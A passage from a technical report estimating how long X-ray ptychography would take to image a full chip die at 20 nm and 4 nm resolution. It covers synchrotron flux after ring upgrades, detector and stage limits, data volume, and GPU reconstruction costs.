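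Two other documents from the same institute divide up the gain differently.

| Source of the gain | Holler and colleagues | Menzel | SLS 2.0 optics concept | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 100 | about 32 | 60–300, including the undulator | New ring |
| Undulator | Not separate | about 3 | Included above | New undulator |
| Bandwidth | 10 | 10 | Almost 100 | Multilayer monochromator |
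| Focusing optics | 10 | 10 | Not counted | New mirrors |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Ring and rebuilt beamline |

In Menzel's breakdown of the 100-fold gain, the narrower electron beam accounts for a factor of about 32, close to the 37-fold drop in emittance, and the rest requires a better undulator. Menzel also estimated that moving the existing beamline to the new ring with few changes would raise the flux only about tenfold and cost about 300,000 Swiss francs. For the full 10,000-fold gain, PSI would have to redesign the beamline for about 4 million francs, not counting staff. That is cheap compared with a new ring, so money is not a good reason to stop at the tenfold gain.

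All three versions also depend on photon energy. In the 2024 concept, the ring and undulator together give a gain of 60 to 300, depending on the energy, and the overall gain varies by a factor of ten. The bandwidth factor is larger than in the other two because the designers compare the multilayer with a crystal monochromator and count nearly all the extra bandwidth as gain. Menzel instead counts only photons that are "sufficiently coherent". Menzel's method seems the better guide for high-resolution ptychography.

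The tenfold gain from focusing comes from recovering photons that a zone plate would have wasted, so it applies only to flux figures that account for that loss. Bunk's 5 × 10^9 appears not to, because it describes the beamline without a zone plate. If so, the fully rebuilt beamline would deliver about 5 × 10^12 coherent photons per second to the die, rather than 5 × 10^13.

The extra brightness also heats the optics more intensely. The new undulators produce up to 8.9 kW, nearly twice as much as the old ones. Absorbers and slits remove most of it, so less than 100 W enters the beamline in normal operation, compared with 300–400 W before. But the power density on the axis triples, and the monochromators need cooling with liquid nitrogen to keep their shape. This is another reason a beamline designed for an old ring can't simply take all the light from a new one.

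### What the upgraded rings deliver so far

PSI replaced the Swiss ring between October 2023 and the end of 2024, but the forecast for cSAXS remains untested. As of July 2026, PSI's beamline page reports that PSI had to postpone installing the mirrors and that commissioning continues. It lists both total and coherent flux as still to be determined. Much of the new equipment is already there. Holler's *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* describes an entirely new optics concept for the beamline and a fast shutter built to cope with the expected power. The design still allows experimenters to use zone plates, but they would then lose part or all of the gain from better focusing. The mirrors are meant to produce a spot as small as about 3 µm by 2 µm, close to the 2 µm used for the first chip images.

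A comparison is possible at PXIII, another beamline on the same ring, which is used for protein crystals. PSI's *Sharper, smaller, brighter* describes clear gains in its beam quality after the upgrade. But PXIII takes its light from a bending magnet, and such beamlines don't use the new ring's full brightness. Its results confirm that the electron beam has improved, but they don't show how many coherent photons an undulator beamline will get.

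The Advanced Photon Source (APS) is further along. It shut down in April 2023, and by August 2024 its operators had measured the lowest electron-beam emittance of any synchrotron light source, according to *Advanced Photon Source achieves world-record electron beam emittance measurement* (2024). The upgrade should raise brightness and coherent flux about a hundredfold. HPCAT's *APS Upgrade Update* reports that the project received final approval in January 2026 and that the facility is fully operational. Here too, the work went far beyond replacing the ring, with a set of new beamlines and upgrades to 14 existing ones (Preissner, 2025, *The PtychoProbe at the new APS*). PtychoProbe, the last of the new beamlines, was due to open to users in mid-2026. According to *The PtychoProbe Beamline*, it can map areas of 10 mm by 10 mm, the size of the reference die, but only in two dimensions. For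 3D images, the sample can be at most 3 mm across.

A record-low emittance is good evidence of a bright source, but it doesn't measure how many coherent photons reach a chip. Experimenters find that number by counting all the photons, for example with a calibrated diode, and determining what share of them is coherent. Ptychography can measure the coherent share, because a program can split the measured beam into several parts that do not interfere with each other. Researchers have done this at the CoSAXS beamline at MAX IV, the Swedish laboratory that pioneered the multi-bend design. Simulations for that beamline had predicted 10^12 to 10^13 photons per second at 7.1 keV, up to a tenth of them coherent. This would give at most 10^11 to 10^12 coherent photons per second, and about half as many at 10 keV if the brightness stayed the same.

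The European Synchrotron (ESRF) in Grenoble has also rebuilt its ring, as the Extremely Brilliant Source. *Experimental comparison of X-ray ptychographic and holographic nanotomography of metal-stained neuronal tissue* reports a flux of 1.1 × 10^11 photons per second at 17 keV, measured with a diode at ID16A, one of the ESRF's nano-imaging beamlines, using multilayer optics and a bandwidth of 1%. This is the total flux in the focused beam, so the coherent flux can be no higher. The total is 22 times the calculated coherent flux of the old Swiss beamline, despite the penalty for a higher photon energy.

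*Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) gives a design brightness for HEPS of up to 4 × 10^21 in the usual units. If the ring reached that at 10 keV, it would supply 6 × 10^13 coherent photons per second within a 0.1% bandwidth. The crystal monochromators on the beamline used in that experiment would leave about 6 × 10^12 per second, before any losses in the mirrors.

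Several older rings are at earlier stages. Elettra in Trieste scheduled its conversion to Elettra 2.0 for 2025. In *HF-SAXS 2.0* (2025), a plan for one of its beamlines, CERIC-ERIC expects three times the flux and ten times the flux density at 11.4 keV. That beamline is for X-ray scattering and takes its light from a wiggler, which is like an undulator but has stronger magnets and produces less orderly light, so its modest gain is a poor guide to what Elettra could offer for ptychography. Berkeley's Advanced Light Source is also due for an upgrade, but its main strength is at energies too low for a die. Planned dates for such projects deserve some caution. In early 2021, Du and colleagues still expected the APS to shut down in 2022, and the final approval came about four years after that date.

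### The shortest possible time for the reference die

The table divides two photon totals, both at 20 nm, by the flux of each beam. The cautious total is 8 × 10^17, and the lower one, for a thinned die, is 1 × 10^17. The table assumes that the beam never stops and that every photon is useful.

| Beam | Photons per second | Cautious total | Thinned die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cSAXS, calculated coherent flux | 5 × 10^9 | 5 years | 230 days |
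| ESRF ID16A, measured total flux | 1.1 × 10^11 | 84 days | 11 days |
| Rebuilt cSAXS, 1,000 times the old flux | 5 × 10^12 | 44 hours | 6 hours |
| HEPS, from design brightness at 10 keV | 6 × 10^13 | 4 hours | 28 minutes |
| Ideal case of Du and colleagues | 1.4 × 10^14 | 100 minutes | 12 minutes |

The beams' photon energies range from 10 to 17 keV, and the number of photons needed varies somewhat with energy. For the dies in the table, this changes the times by at most about a factor of two, which is small compared with the differences between rows.

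The last row comes from Du and colleagues' estimate that X-rays could image a millimetre-sized piece of silicon with copper features at 20 nm in about a minute. The reference die has 100 times the area, so it would take about 100 minutes. The table gives the flux needed to deliver the cautious total in that time. Their specimen was a cylinder as thick as it was wide, so X-rays have to cross much more silicon in it than in a thin die. If anything, the scaling therefore overstates the time for the die.

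Other assumptions make the 100-minute estimate optimistic. Du and colleagues used the brightness that the APS and the Berkeley ring were expected to reach after their upgrades, and at every photon energy they chose the best of several planned undulators, whereas a real beamline has one or two. They assumed that the flux gained from a 1% bandwidth would cancel the losses in four mirrors, which is reasonable for multilayer optics but overstates the flux a hundredfold for a beamline with a crystal monochromator and mirrors of the same quality. They also left out the time spent moving the sample and reading out the detector.

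Still, other estimates are not far from the ideal. The design brightness of HEPS implies about 4 hours, if a wide bandwidth again makes up for the losses, and the rebuilt cSAXS would need just under two days. It is therefore reasonable to expect a well-equipped beamline on a fourth-generation ring to have enough flux to image a full die at 20 nm in between two hours and two days. However, the measured flux at ID16A is more than a thousand times below the ideal, and the higher photon energy explains only a small part of that gap. The short times are based on design figures until cSAXS or a similar beamline publishes a measured coherent flux.

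At a resolution of 4 nm, the fourth-power law multiplies every time in the table by 625. Even in the ideal case, the reference die would take 43 days at the cautious total, or five days once thinned. At the flux measured at ID16A, it would take more than 140 years at the cautious total. In the ideal case at 20 nm, a small verification chip of 25 mm² would take 25 minutes, a quarter of the time for the reference die, and a large accelerator of 800 mm² would take about 13 hours.

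### What else had to change in Grenoble

The ESRF's experience shows why more photons do not automatically mean faster images. *Scaling up X-ray holographic nanotomography for neuronal tissue imaging* (Livingstone, Bosch and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort to make fuller use of the upgraded source when imaging brain tissue at ID16A. The method captures a whole field of view at once instead of scanning a spot across it. The team records 2,000 projections at each of four distances from the focus.

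With the old camera, a measurement with 8,000 exposures of 0.2 seconds took 173 minutes, of which the exposures took only 27. An infinitely bright source would therefore have saved less than a sixth of the time. Reading out the camera and moving the sample took most of the remaining time. The stage shifted the sample slightly between projections to suppress ring-shaped errors in the images.

Livingstone and colleagues first switched to a camera that reads out in a twelfth of the time. This cut the time per frame from 0.95 to 0.26 seconds, but the whole measurement became only 10% shorter, at 156 minutes. The resolution stayed at about 235 nm, while the contrast-to-noise ratio fell by about 15%. They saved more time by rotating the sample continuously instead of stopping at every angle, which cut a test on a larger sample from 169 to 75 minutes. Continuous rotation ruled out the small shifts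 used to prevent ring errors, so software had to remove the rings afterwards, but the images were slightly less noisy.

Together, the changes made measurements 2.5 to 3 times faster, so a scan that once took about four hours would now take as little as 80 minutes. That gain is useful but far smaller than the hundredfold or more that designers expect from new rings. The resolution was also about twelve times coarser than an inspector of chip wiring would need, and ptychography involves far more movement of the beam or the sample. Deng (2024), in *Unlocking the potential of ptychographic imaging with upgraded coherent sources*, expects the new rings to speed up coherent imaging by several orders of magnitude, but only if instruments and reconstruction programs improve too.

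## Detectors and sample stages

A ptychographic scan needs at least one frame, meaning one recorded diffraction pattern, for every position of the beam on the die. If the spot is 2 µm wide and moves in steps of 1 µm, neighbouring spots overlap well, and a die of 10 mm by 10 mm has 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 positions. With the 2,000 projections of the Swiss measurement, this gives

10^8 × 2,000 = 2 × 10^11 frames.

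Recording all 2 × 10^11 frames at 2,000 frames per second (2 kHz) takes 10^8 seconds, or about three years. That was the detector's top speed in the Advanced Photon Source experiment described in *Deep learning at the edge enables real-time streaming ptychographic imaging*. At a million frames per second (1 MHz), it would take just over two days. The small verification chip needs a quarter of the time, about nine months at 2 kHz or 14 hours at 1 MHz.

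More flux changes neither figure. A thinned die needs about 1 × 10^17 photons in total, or 500,000 per frame. The fully rebuilt cSAXS beamline should deliver 500,000 photons in 0.1 microseconds, but a 2 kHz detector takes 500 microseconds per frame. Photons that arrive in the rest of that time would mostly just add to the radiation dose, so the operators would have to weaken the beam.

The frame count is approximate. The die may need only half as many positions because it lies at a slant. But a thick circuit layer needs more projections than a thin one, and many experiments use much smaller steps.

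### Why a larger spot saves frames but not pixels

Widening the beam reduces the number of frames but not the total number of pixels. A spot 10 µm wide, moved in steps of 5 µm, needs a twenty-fifth as many frames as the 2 µm spot, but each frame needs 25 times as many pixels. This is because a wider spot produces finer detail in the diffraction pattern, and the image computed from a frame has to be wide enough to hold the whole spot. With 10 nm pixels in that image, a frame of 256 × 256 pixels covers 2.56 µm, which is enough for the 2 µm spot. The 10 µm spot needs about 1,280 × 1,280 pixels.

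The total number of pixel readings therefore stays the same. For the reference die it is 2 × 10^11 frames times 65,536 pixels, or 1.3 × 10^16. The relevant measure of a detector's speed is the number of pixels it can read per second, since a high frame rate is of little use if the frames are tiny. At 4 nm resolution, each projection has 25 times as many pixels and five times as many projections are needed, so the total is 125 times as large.

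A wider spot also needs a beam with a narrower bandwidth. In the geometry of the first chip experiments, a 10 µm spot produces a pattern with details about 0.15 mm across at the detector. For 20 nm features, a bandwidth of 1% would smear the outer part of the pattern over 0.37 mm. The experimenters would have to narrow the bandwidth to about 0.4% and give up more than half of the flux they had gained from multilayer mirrors.

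### A circuit scan that spent its time recording

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, give the timings of a real scan at the Advanced Photon Source, from before its upgrade. The sample was a piece of a 16 nm generation chip, 25 µm by 93 µm and 4 µm thick. The team turned it from −70.4 to +70.4 degrees in steps of 0.4 degrees and recorded about 60,000 frames at each angle, at 500 frames per second. (These steps make 353 angles, but the team reports using 349 projections, and only that number fits the total time.)

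Each projection took 129 seconds, of which 120 were spent recording 60,000 frames at 500 frames per second. The detector was recording for 93% of the 12.5-hour scan. Moving the sample and all other overhead took the remaining 7%.

The frame rate limited the speed of the scan, but the detector could run faster than the 500 frames per second used. *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (Batey, Rau and Cipiccia, 2022), from the Diamond Light Source in Britain, describes the same model as capable of running continuously at 3 kHz. At that rate, the Argonne team would have recorded a projection in 20 seconds. If the overhead had stayed at 9 seconds per projection, the scan would have taken 2.8 hours. The sixfold gain in frame rate would have made the scan only about 4.4 times faster, because overhead would have grown to nearly a third of the time. Each frame would also have received only a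 sixth of the photons, and the old ring might not have been able to make up the difference. So extra flux can help a scan like this one only if the detector also runs faster.

The team scanned about 26 positions per square micrometre, compared with one in the calculation for the reference die. Strong overlap between positions makes the reconstruction more reliable. At that density, imaging a full die with 2,000 projections would take about 5 × 10^12 frames, and even a megahertz detector would need two months to record them.

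### Frame rate and count rate

Most of these experiments use photon-counting detectors. Each X-ray photon releases a small cloud of electric charge in the detector's sensor layer. A voltage pulls the charge to the electrode of a pixel, whose circuit registers a pulse and adds one to its count. The circuit doesn't count pulses too weak to come from a photon, so the readout adds almost no noise.

After each frame, the detector has to send out the count from every pixel. Using fewer bits per count makes this faster. Diamond's detector can run at up to 3 kHz with 12 bits, which allow each pixel to count to 4,095. With 4 bits it can reach 9 kHz, but each pixel can count only to 15, and the detector can sustain that rate for only 30 seconds.

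*Linking Scientific Instruments and Computation* (Vescovi, Chard and colleagues, 2022) mentions detectors that record megapixel frames at 2 kHz with 16 bits per pixel or at 50 kHz with 2 bits. Taken literally, the second setting reads 50 billion pixels per second, but the paper's data rate of about 4 gigabytes per second would carry only about a third of that. Two bits also limit each pixel to a count of three photons per frame. A frame of the thinned reference die would average about three photons per pixel, but most photons pass through a chip almost undeflected and land near the centre of the pattern, where the counts would overflow.

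The other limit is how quickly a single pixel can count. If photons arrive too close together, their pulses merge and the circuit misses some of them. *Counting on the future* (Deng, Miceli and Jacobsen, 2023) puts the usual limit at around 1 million photons per pixel per second, or slightly more with corrections. *Data acquisition from high-rate detectors at MAX IV* (Bell, Cascella and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 10 million. The detector used at HEPS in *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* has the same maximum, even though HEPS is one of the brightest sources in the world.

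For the reference die, this limit is as serious as the frame rate. Imaging a thinned die in just over two days puts about 2 × 10^11 photons on the detector every second. With each pixel limited to 10 million a second, the photons would have to be spread evenly over at least 20,000 pixels, nearly a third of a 256 × 256 frame. The bright centre of the pattern covers a much smaller area, so its pixels would lose counts. At the full flux of the rebuilt cSAXS, the average over the whole frame would be about three times the limit.

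Charge-integrating detectors avoid this problem. They measure the total charge that builds up in a pixel during a frame. Since all the photons have nearly the same energy, dividing that total by the charge from one photon gives the number of photons. Deng, Miceli and Jacobsen describe a Japanese charge-integrating detector that recorded about 250 million photons per pixel per second in a ptychography experiment with 10 nm resolution. These detectors lack the threshold that keeps noise out of photon counters, so they need careful calibration to measure the faint signals far from the centre of the diffraction pattern, which reveal the finest wires. A beamline for protein crystals at MAX IV already uses a charge-integrating detector alongside a photon counter, because its beam delivers up to 10^15 photons per second.

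### How far today's detectors are from a megahertz

Du and colleagues concluded that ptychography of large samples would need dramatic advances in frame rate, and gave the example of 1 MHz for frames of 256 × 256 pixels. That means reading about 66 billion pixels per second. The table compares this target with existing detectors, assuming that the spot matches the frame so that every pixel is useful, and that recording never stops.

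| Detector | Frames per second | Pixels per frame | Pixels per second | Reference die at 20 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiger2, as used at CoSAXS | 500 | 4.5 million | 2.2 billion | 68 days |
| Eiger X 500K, without a break | 3,000 | 530,000 | 1.6 billion | 95 days |
| SELUN, full readout | 30,000 | 37,000 | 1.1 billion | 137 days |
| Large charge-integrating detector | 2,000 | 4.5 million | 9 billion | 17 days |
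| Target of Du and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 66,000 | 66 billion | 2.3 days |

The times are shorter than three years because a 256 × 256 frame uses only about an eighth of the 2 kHz detector's pixels. They are lower bounds, because using all of the large CoSAXS detector would require a coherent spot about 16 µm wide and a correspondingly narrow band of wavelengths.

Frame rate alone is misleading, because SELUN's highest frame rate doesn't shorten the scan of a die. DECTRIS, which makes the detector, advertises 120 kHz for continuous recording, sixty times the rate behind the three-year figure. At that speed, SELUN merges its pixels in groups of four, leaving 96 × 96 per frame, and reads the same number of pixels per second as at 30 kHz. With 10 nm image pixels, such a frame covers less than 1 µm, too little for a 2 µm spot. SELUN's tolerance for bright light is more useful here. Its stated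 maximum of 4.5 billion photons per second per square millimetre equals 45 million per second per pixel, several times the figure from MAX IV.

The charge-integrating detector in the table, also from DECTRIS, records more than 10,000 photons per pixel in a frame and outputs up to 18 gigabytes per second. It comes closest to the target but is still a factor of seven short. At 16 bits per pixel, a million frames of 256 × 256 pixels per second would produce 131 gigabytes of raw data per second.

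*Strategies for on-chip digital data compression for X-ray pixel detectors* (2020) gives speeds of 5 to 10 MHz for detectors that record in short bursts. These detectors store frames in internal memory, typically a few hundred, and then have to stop recording to send them out. This suits the brief pulses of a free-electron laser much better than a scan of 2 × 10^11 frames. The same paper proposes compressing the data on the detector chip, so that each frame takes less time to send. *Fast digital lossy compression for X-ray ptychographic data* proposes compression that discards some of the information. An inspector would have to check that this never erases the weak signals from a small alteration.

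Beamlines often record frames much more slowly than their detectors allow. Bell and colleagues list a typical maximum of 100 frames per second at NanoMAX, the nano-imaging beamline at MAX IV, and 500 at CoSAXS. They explain that the type of experiment, slower instruments running alongside, or the speed of the motors can limit the rate. At 100 frames per second, the 2 × 10^11 frames of the reference die would take 63 years.

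### Moving the die without losing its position

In a step scan, the stage moves the sample, waits for the vibration to die down, and holds still while the detector records. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia put the overhead of the best step-scan systems at 5 milliseconds per position, which limits them to 200 frames per second. For the reference die, this overhead alone would total 32 years. Du and colleagues found their ideal exposure times far too short for a stage that stops at every position.

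In a continuous scan, the stage sweeps along a row while the detector keeps recording, which cuts the overhead per frame from milliseconds to microseconds. The sample's movement during each exposure also blurs the pattern. Software can account for the blur by treating the moving beam as a combination of several beams, called modes. The Diamond team estimates the number of modes by dividing the distance moved during an exposure by twice the size of an image pixel. For a movement of 1 µm and pixels of 10 nm, this gives 50 modes, compared with six or fewer in their tests of different speeds. More modes require more computing. Shorter exposures reduce the blur, but the detector then misses the photons that arrive between them.

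At 1 MHz and 1 µm per frame, the die has to move at 1 metre per second. The stage at Diamond moved at about half a millimetre per second in its fastest test. A stage that could reach the higher speed would still have to brake and reverse at the end of every row. At an acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice that of free fall, each turn takes 0.1 seconds. With 10,000 rows in each of 2,000 projections, the turns would take 23 days, ten times as long as the recording.

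A wider spot helps here, even though it doesn't reduce the number of pixels. With steps of 5 µm and frames of 1,280 × 1,280 pixels, a detector that meets the target for pixels per second runs at 40 kHz, and the stage moves at 0.2 metres per second. There are a fifth as many rows and each turn takes a fifth as long, so the turns take 22 hours in total. The best spot size is a compromise, because a wider spot demands less of the stage but requires a beam that is coherent across the spot's full width.

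The reconstruction also requires the beam's position on the sample in each frame. At 1 metre per second, a timing error of 20 nanoseconds puts that position off by 20 nm. The control electronics at Diamond could calculate positions only 1,000 times per second and log them 3,000 times per second. To reach 9,000 frames per second, the team let the detector take extra frames between the logged positions, estimated the missing positions afterwards, and had the reconstruction program correct them. The program can do this because the frames overlap, but it works best when the first estimates are good. *Rapid scanning ptychography with 3D real-time position registration at HXN beamline* (Gao, 2024) describes a stage at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States that tracks the sample in three dimensions with laser interferometers, which measure tiny movements by the interference of light.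 The stage scans continuously at 1,000 frames per second, the top speed of the detector, and the fastest 3D scans take an hour per sample.

The 4 nm chip images relied on a technique that *Soft x-ray ptychography with SOPHIE* (2025) lists as burst ptychography. It replaces one long exposure at each position with several short ones in quick succession. The sample drifts and vibrates very little during each short exposure, and the program can calculate a separate position for each before combining them. This allows sharper images with an imperfect stage, but it multiplies the number of frames. With ten exposures per position, the reference die would take 2 × 10^12 frames, or 23 days at 1 MHz.

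### Recent cuts in scanning time

The 3D scan at Diamond in 2022 had the opposite problem to the Argonne scan. The team imaged a 20 µm cube of battery material with 600 projections of 3,000 frames each. At 2,000 frames per second, recording took 15 minutes, but the whole scan took three hours because the electronics were slow to write out the stage positions. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia expected a faster readout system to cut the total to about 15 minutes.

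Two years later the beamline had a faster detector and a new way of collecting data. *Sub-hour 3D ptychography at I13-1* (Batey, Cipiccia and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 100,000 frames per second, projections in less than a second and 3D scans in under an hour. Its summary gives neither the resolution nor the size of the samples, so the gain for chips is hard to judge. In the 2022 images, resolution had worsened from about 50 nm at a few hundred frames per second to 285 nm at 9,000, partly because the team had made the beam less coherent to get more photons from an older ring. A fourth-generation ring should ease this trade-off between coherence and flux, although Batey and colleagues still call it a challenge to turn extra flux into more scientific output.

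In *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography*, Wirtensohn, Flenner and colleagues (2026) in Hamburg cut overhead by changing the order of the sample's movements. They used near-field ptychography, in which a wide, patterned beam covers the whole sample and each projection takes only 16 frames, one at each of 16 sample positions. The usual method records all 16 positions at one angle before turning to the next, so with about 1,500 angles, the motors stop roughly 24,000 times. The team instead recorded every angle at one position while the sample turned continuously, then moved it to the next position, which left only 16 such moves.

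The team reports that overhead fell 11-fold, from 3 hours 20 minutes to 18 minutes, in scans of a pillar of elephant ivory. The total time fell only from 6 hours 4 minutes to 3 hours 41 minutes, because the exposures still took nearly three and a half hours. The figures for the slower scan are inconsistent, since subtracting its 3 hours 24 minutes of exposure from the total leaves an overhead of 2 hours 40 minutes, and the reduction would then be about ninefold. Both scans had a resolution of about 270 nm. The faster scan spread the frames for each projection over its whole duration, so the pattern in the beam had to stay unchanged for hours. Sandpaper, which researchers often use to create the pattern, drifted too much, so the team replaced it with a laser-engraved diamond plate.

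This trick is of little use for a die. Wirtensohn and colleagues point out that the more common far-field ptychography needs hundreds or thousands of positions at each angle, so sideways movement matters more than rotation. The reference die has 10^8 positions, so it would have to make 10^8 separate turns. It is far more practical to scan across the die at full speed and pause only to change the angle. In 2014, *Coherent imaging at the diffraction limit* predicted that using a thousandfold gain in photons would probably require continuous movement along three axes at once.

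A better detector can also help where photons are scarce. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) imaged part of a 130 nm generation chip in a laboratory at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, without a synchrotron. An electron microscope fires its beam at a thin layer of platinum on the back of the thinned chip, and the platinum gives off X-rays that cast an enlarged shadow of the wiring on the detector. The method is ordinary tomography with a very small source and doesn't need coherent light.

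Fonseca and colleagues replaced a 240-pixel spectrometer with a photon counter that has more than 4 million pixels. The time to scan the same region fell from about 240 hours to just over 10, and the new detector collected 40 times as many photons. They conclude from their analysis of the new image that less than two hours of scanning could have given comparable quality. Most of the gain comes from the detector's size, which lets it catch a much larger share of the X-rays leaving the chip. That gain would not carry over to a synchrotron, where the detector already catches most of the useful beam. The region was about 1,200 cubic micrometres, and the resolution was 75 to 80 nm. At ten hours per region, imaging the circuit layer of the reference die would take more than 900 years on this instrument.

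## Data volume and reconstruction computing

Imaging the reference die produces 2 × 10^11 frames of 256 × 256 pixels. At 2 bytes per pixel, that is 26 petabytes (PB, millions of gigabytes) of raw data. The finished image takes up 4 PB, since the die contains 10^15 voxels of 10 nm (10^6 × 10^6 × 1,000) and each takes 4 bytes. At 4 nm resolution both totals grow 125-fold, to 3,300 PB of raw data and 500 PB for the image.

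One copy of 26 PB would fill nearly 900 hard drives of 30 terabytes (TB). Storing that would be easy for a large data centre but not for a beamline. Vescovi and colleagues automated the data processing for five kinds of experiment, most of them at the Advanced Photon Source, and by 2022 these had transferred about 108 TB in total. Imaging the reference die would produce 240 times as much. The same team puts the output of a current ptychography detector at about 20 gigabits per second (Gbps) and expects its successors to produce datasets of several petabytes. *UniPipe* (Mobin, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) cites raw data streams of 300 Gbps for upgraded sources. At that rate, transferring the data for one die would take eight days.

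### What compression can save

Two bytes per pixel is wasteful when most pixels count only a few photons. At the thinned die's average of about three photons per pixel, a code that uses fewer bits for small counts than for large ones needs 3.25 bits per pixel, however unevenly the photons are spread. This shrinks the raw data from 26 PB to about 5 PB without losing any photon counts. One recent benchmark stored its diffraction patterns as 64-bit integers, a format that would produce 105 PB for the same die.

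Other fields reduce their data further by discarding frames. *HeteroViT* (2026) proposes a small neural network on or near the detector that selects which frames to keep within microseconds, because archiving a frame every microsecond would cost roughly billions of dollars a year and a large fraction of the frames have no scientific value. A chip inspector can't discard frames this way, because an altered part of the circuit may look ordinary in any single pattern.

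Once the image exists, the inspector can shrink it much further by recording only whether each voxel contains metal. This takes one bit per voxel, or 125 TB for the die. But a state that doubts the result will want to repeat the reconstruction, which requires the raw data.

### Phase retrieval

Most of the computing goes into turning diffraction patterns into projections by repeatedly correcting a guess. Each correction takes two Fourier transforms per pattern, one to calculate what the current guess would produce at the detector and one to carry the difference between that result and the measured counts back to the sample. A good image takes hundreds of passes through all the patterns.

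Muriithi, Tanner and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Optimisation for Scalable Ptychographic Image Reconstruction*, measured how long a pass takes on one Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. For the standard maximum-likelihood method, their result is very nearly

time per pass = *a* × *K* × *M* × *N*

where *K* is the number of patterns, *N* the number of pixels in each, and *M* the number of modes used to describe the beam. The constant *a* is 0.285 nanoseconds.

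Older and smaller machines take longer per pixel. For the Swiss measurement of a 16 nm chip, *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* reports 4.05 hours for 2,000 projections on ten GTX 1080 gaming GPUs, or about 7 seconds per projection. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* reports 1.7 seconds per pass for 841 patterns on one RTX 5090, using a method that also corrects for imperfect coherence. Dividing each of these times by the number of pixel readings and passes makes them comparable.

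| Reconstruction | Hardware | Patterns | Nanoseconds per pixel and pass | GPU-hours for one pass over the reference die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm chip, Swiss Light Source | 10 × GTX 1080 | 400,000 of 512 × 512 | 1.4 | 5,100 |
| HEPS, correcting for coherence | 1 × RTX 5090 | 841 of 970 × 970 | 2.1 | 7,800 |
| Benchmark, standard method | 1 × H100 | Up to 250,000 of 128 × 128 | 0.29 | 1,000 |

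The newest gaming card is the slowest, and this seems to be largely because its program does more work in each pass. Arithmetic speed is a poor guide anyway. *PtyRAD* (2025), a program for the electron-microscope version of the method, ran on a range of Nvidia GPUs, and its speed rose almost exactly in line with memory bandwidth, the rate at which each GPU could move data in and out of its memory. An inspector renting GPUs should therefore compare memory bandwidth first.

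The computing needed for phase retrieval is proportional to the area of the die, because doubling the area doubles the number of diffraction patterns. For a given area and thickness, it grows as the inverse cube of the resolution, as does the number of pixel readings.

### Alignment, 3D reconstruction and slices

The program next has to align the projections and combine them into a 3D image. In the simplest method, back-projection, it adds up each voxel's share of brightness from every projection. For the reference die this means 10^15 voxels times 2,000 projections, or 2 × 10^18 additions. A GPU that did 100 billion additions a second (an assumed round figure) would need about 5,600 hours, about as long as a few passes of phase retrieval. Alignment repeats much of this work, because each round of matching needs a new provisional 3D image. Ten rounds would still take much less computing than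 hundreds of passes of phase retrieval.

The Swiss chip data point the same way. Alignment, 3D reconstruction and data handling took 13 minutes on one V100 GPU, against 40 GPU-hours for phase retrieval. (The paper gives these computing times for a piece 4.4 µm wide but the measuring time for an area of 26 µm by 38 µm, more than 50 times as large, so scaling them by area would be risky. Counting pixel readings avoids the problem for phase retrieval.)

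As resolution gets finer, the computing time for this stage grows faster than that for phase retrieval. At 4 nm there are 125 times as many voxels and five times as many projections, so this stage requires 625 times as many additions, which would take about 3.5 million GPU-hours per round at the same assumed speed.

Phase retrieval takes more computation for samples thicker than the depth of focus. The slice-by-slice calculation needs a pair of Fourier transforms for each slice, so the work per pattern grows roughly with the number of slices. *phaser* (2025), another program for electron data, takes just under 3 seconds per pass for 6,400 beam positions and 20 slices. That is 1.4 nanoseconds per pixel per slice, about five times the H100 figure for a single layer.

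At 20 nm the reference die needs one slice at 15 keV, or two at 10 keV. At 4 nm and 10 keV it needs at least 30.

### GPU-hours for the reference die

The best basis for an estimate is an experiment that Muriithi and colleagues timed from beginning to end. They used 200,000 diffraction patterns of 128 × 128 pixels, recorded from a tungsten test pattern at the Diamond Light Source. On one H100 GPU, the standard method took 744 seconds and their new method took 165 seconds, not counting the time to load the data. The reference die has exactly 4 million times as many pixel readings. If computing time grows in proportion, reconstructing the die would take about 830,000 GPU-hours with the standard method and 180,000 with the new one.

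The second figure is too low for a die. The new method corrects the image after every small, randomly chosen batch of patterns instead of once per pass, so it needs only about 200 passes, compared with about 800 for the standard method. But each correction updates the whole image. The test pattern had been scanned so densely that each frame added only 15 new image pixels, and these updates took almost no computing time. On the reference die, each frame adds 10,000. With the same number of batches per pass, the team's formula for the running time gives 490,000 GPU-hours, and most of the method's advantage disappears. Larger batches would restore some of it.

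A reasonable estimate for reconstructing one die at 20 nm is therefore 500,000 to 830,000 H100-hours. Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer in Lugano, has about 10,750 GPUs of the same generation and would finish in two to three days if it did nothing else. At an assumed price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour, the computation would cost 1.5 to 2.5 million dollars. Reconstructing the small verification chip would cost a quarter of that, and reconstructing the large accelerator would cost eight times that.

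The estimate depends most heavily on choices made during the scan:

- **Modes.** The calculation assumes one. The 50 that a fast continuous scan may need would multiply the cost of the standard method by 50.
- **Density of the scan.** At the Argonne team's 26 positions per square micrometre, instead of one, the standard method would take more than 20 million GPU-hours.
- **Number of passes.** The Swiss chip images took 1,000. For the reference images in *Towards generalizable deep ptychography neural networks* (Vong, Henke and colleagues, 2025), which include a chip sample, the team ran 5,000. That many would cost the die about 5 million GPU-hours on H100s.

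It is also somewhat unclear when to stop a reconstruction. In the Diamond comparison, each method ran until its own measure of error levelled off. The two methods resolved similar lines in the test pattern, but on other samples the new one kept more fine detail and also more noise. An inspector looking for 20 nm features might have to run either method for longer.

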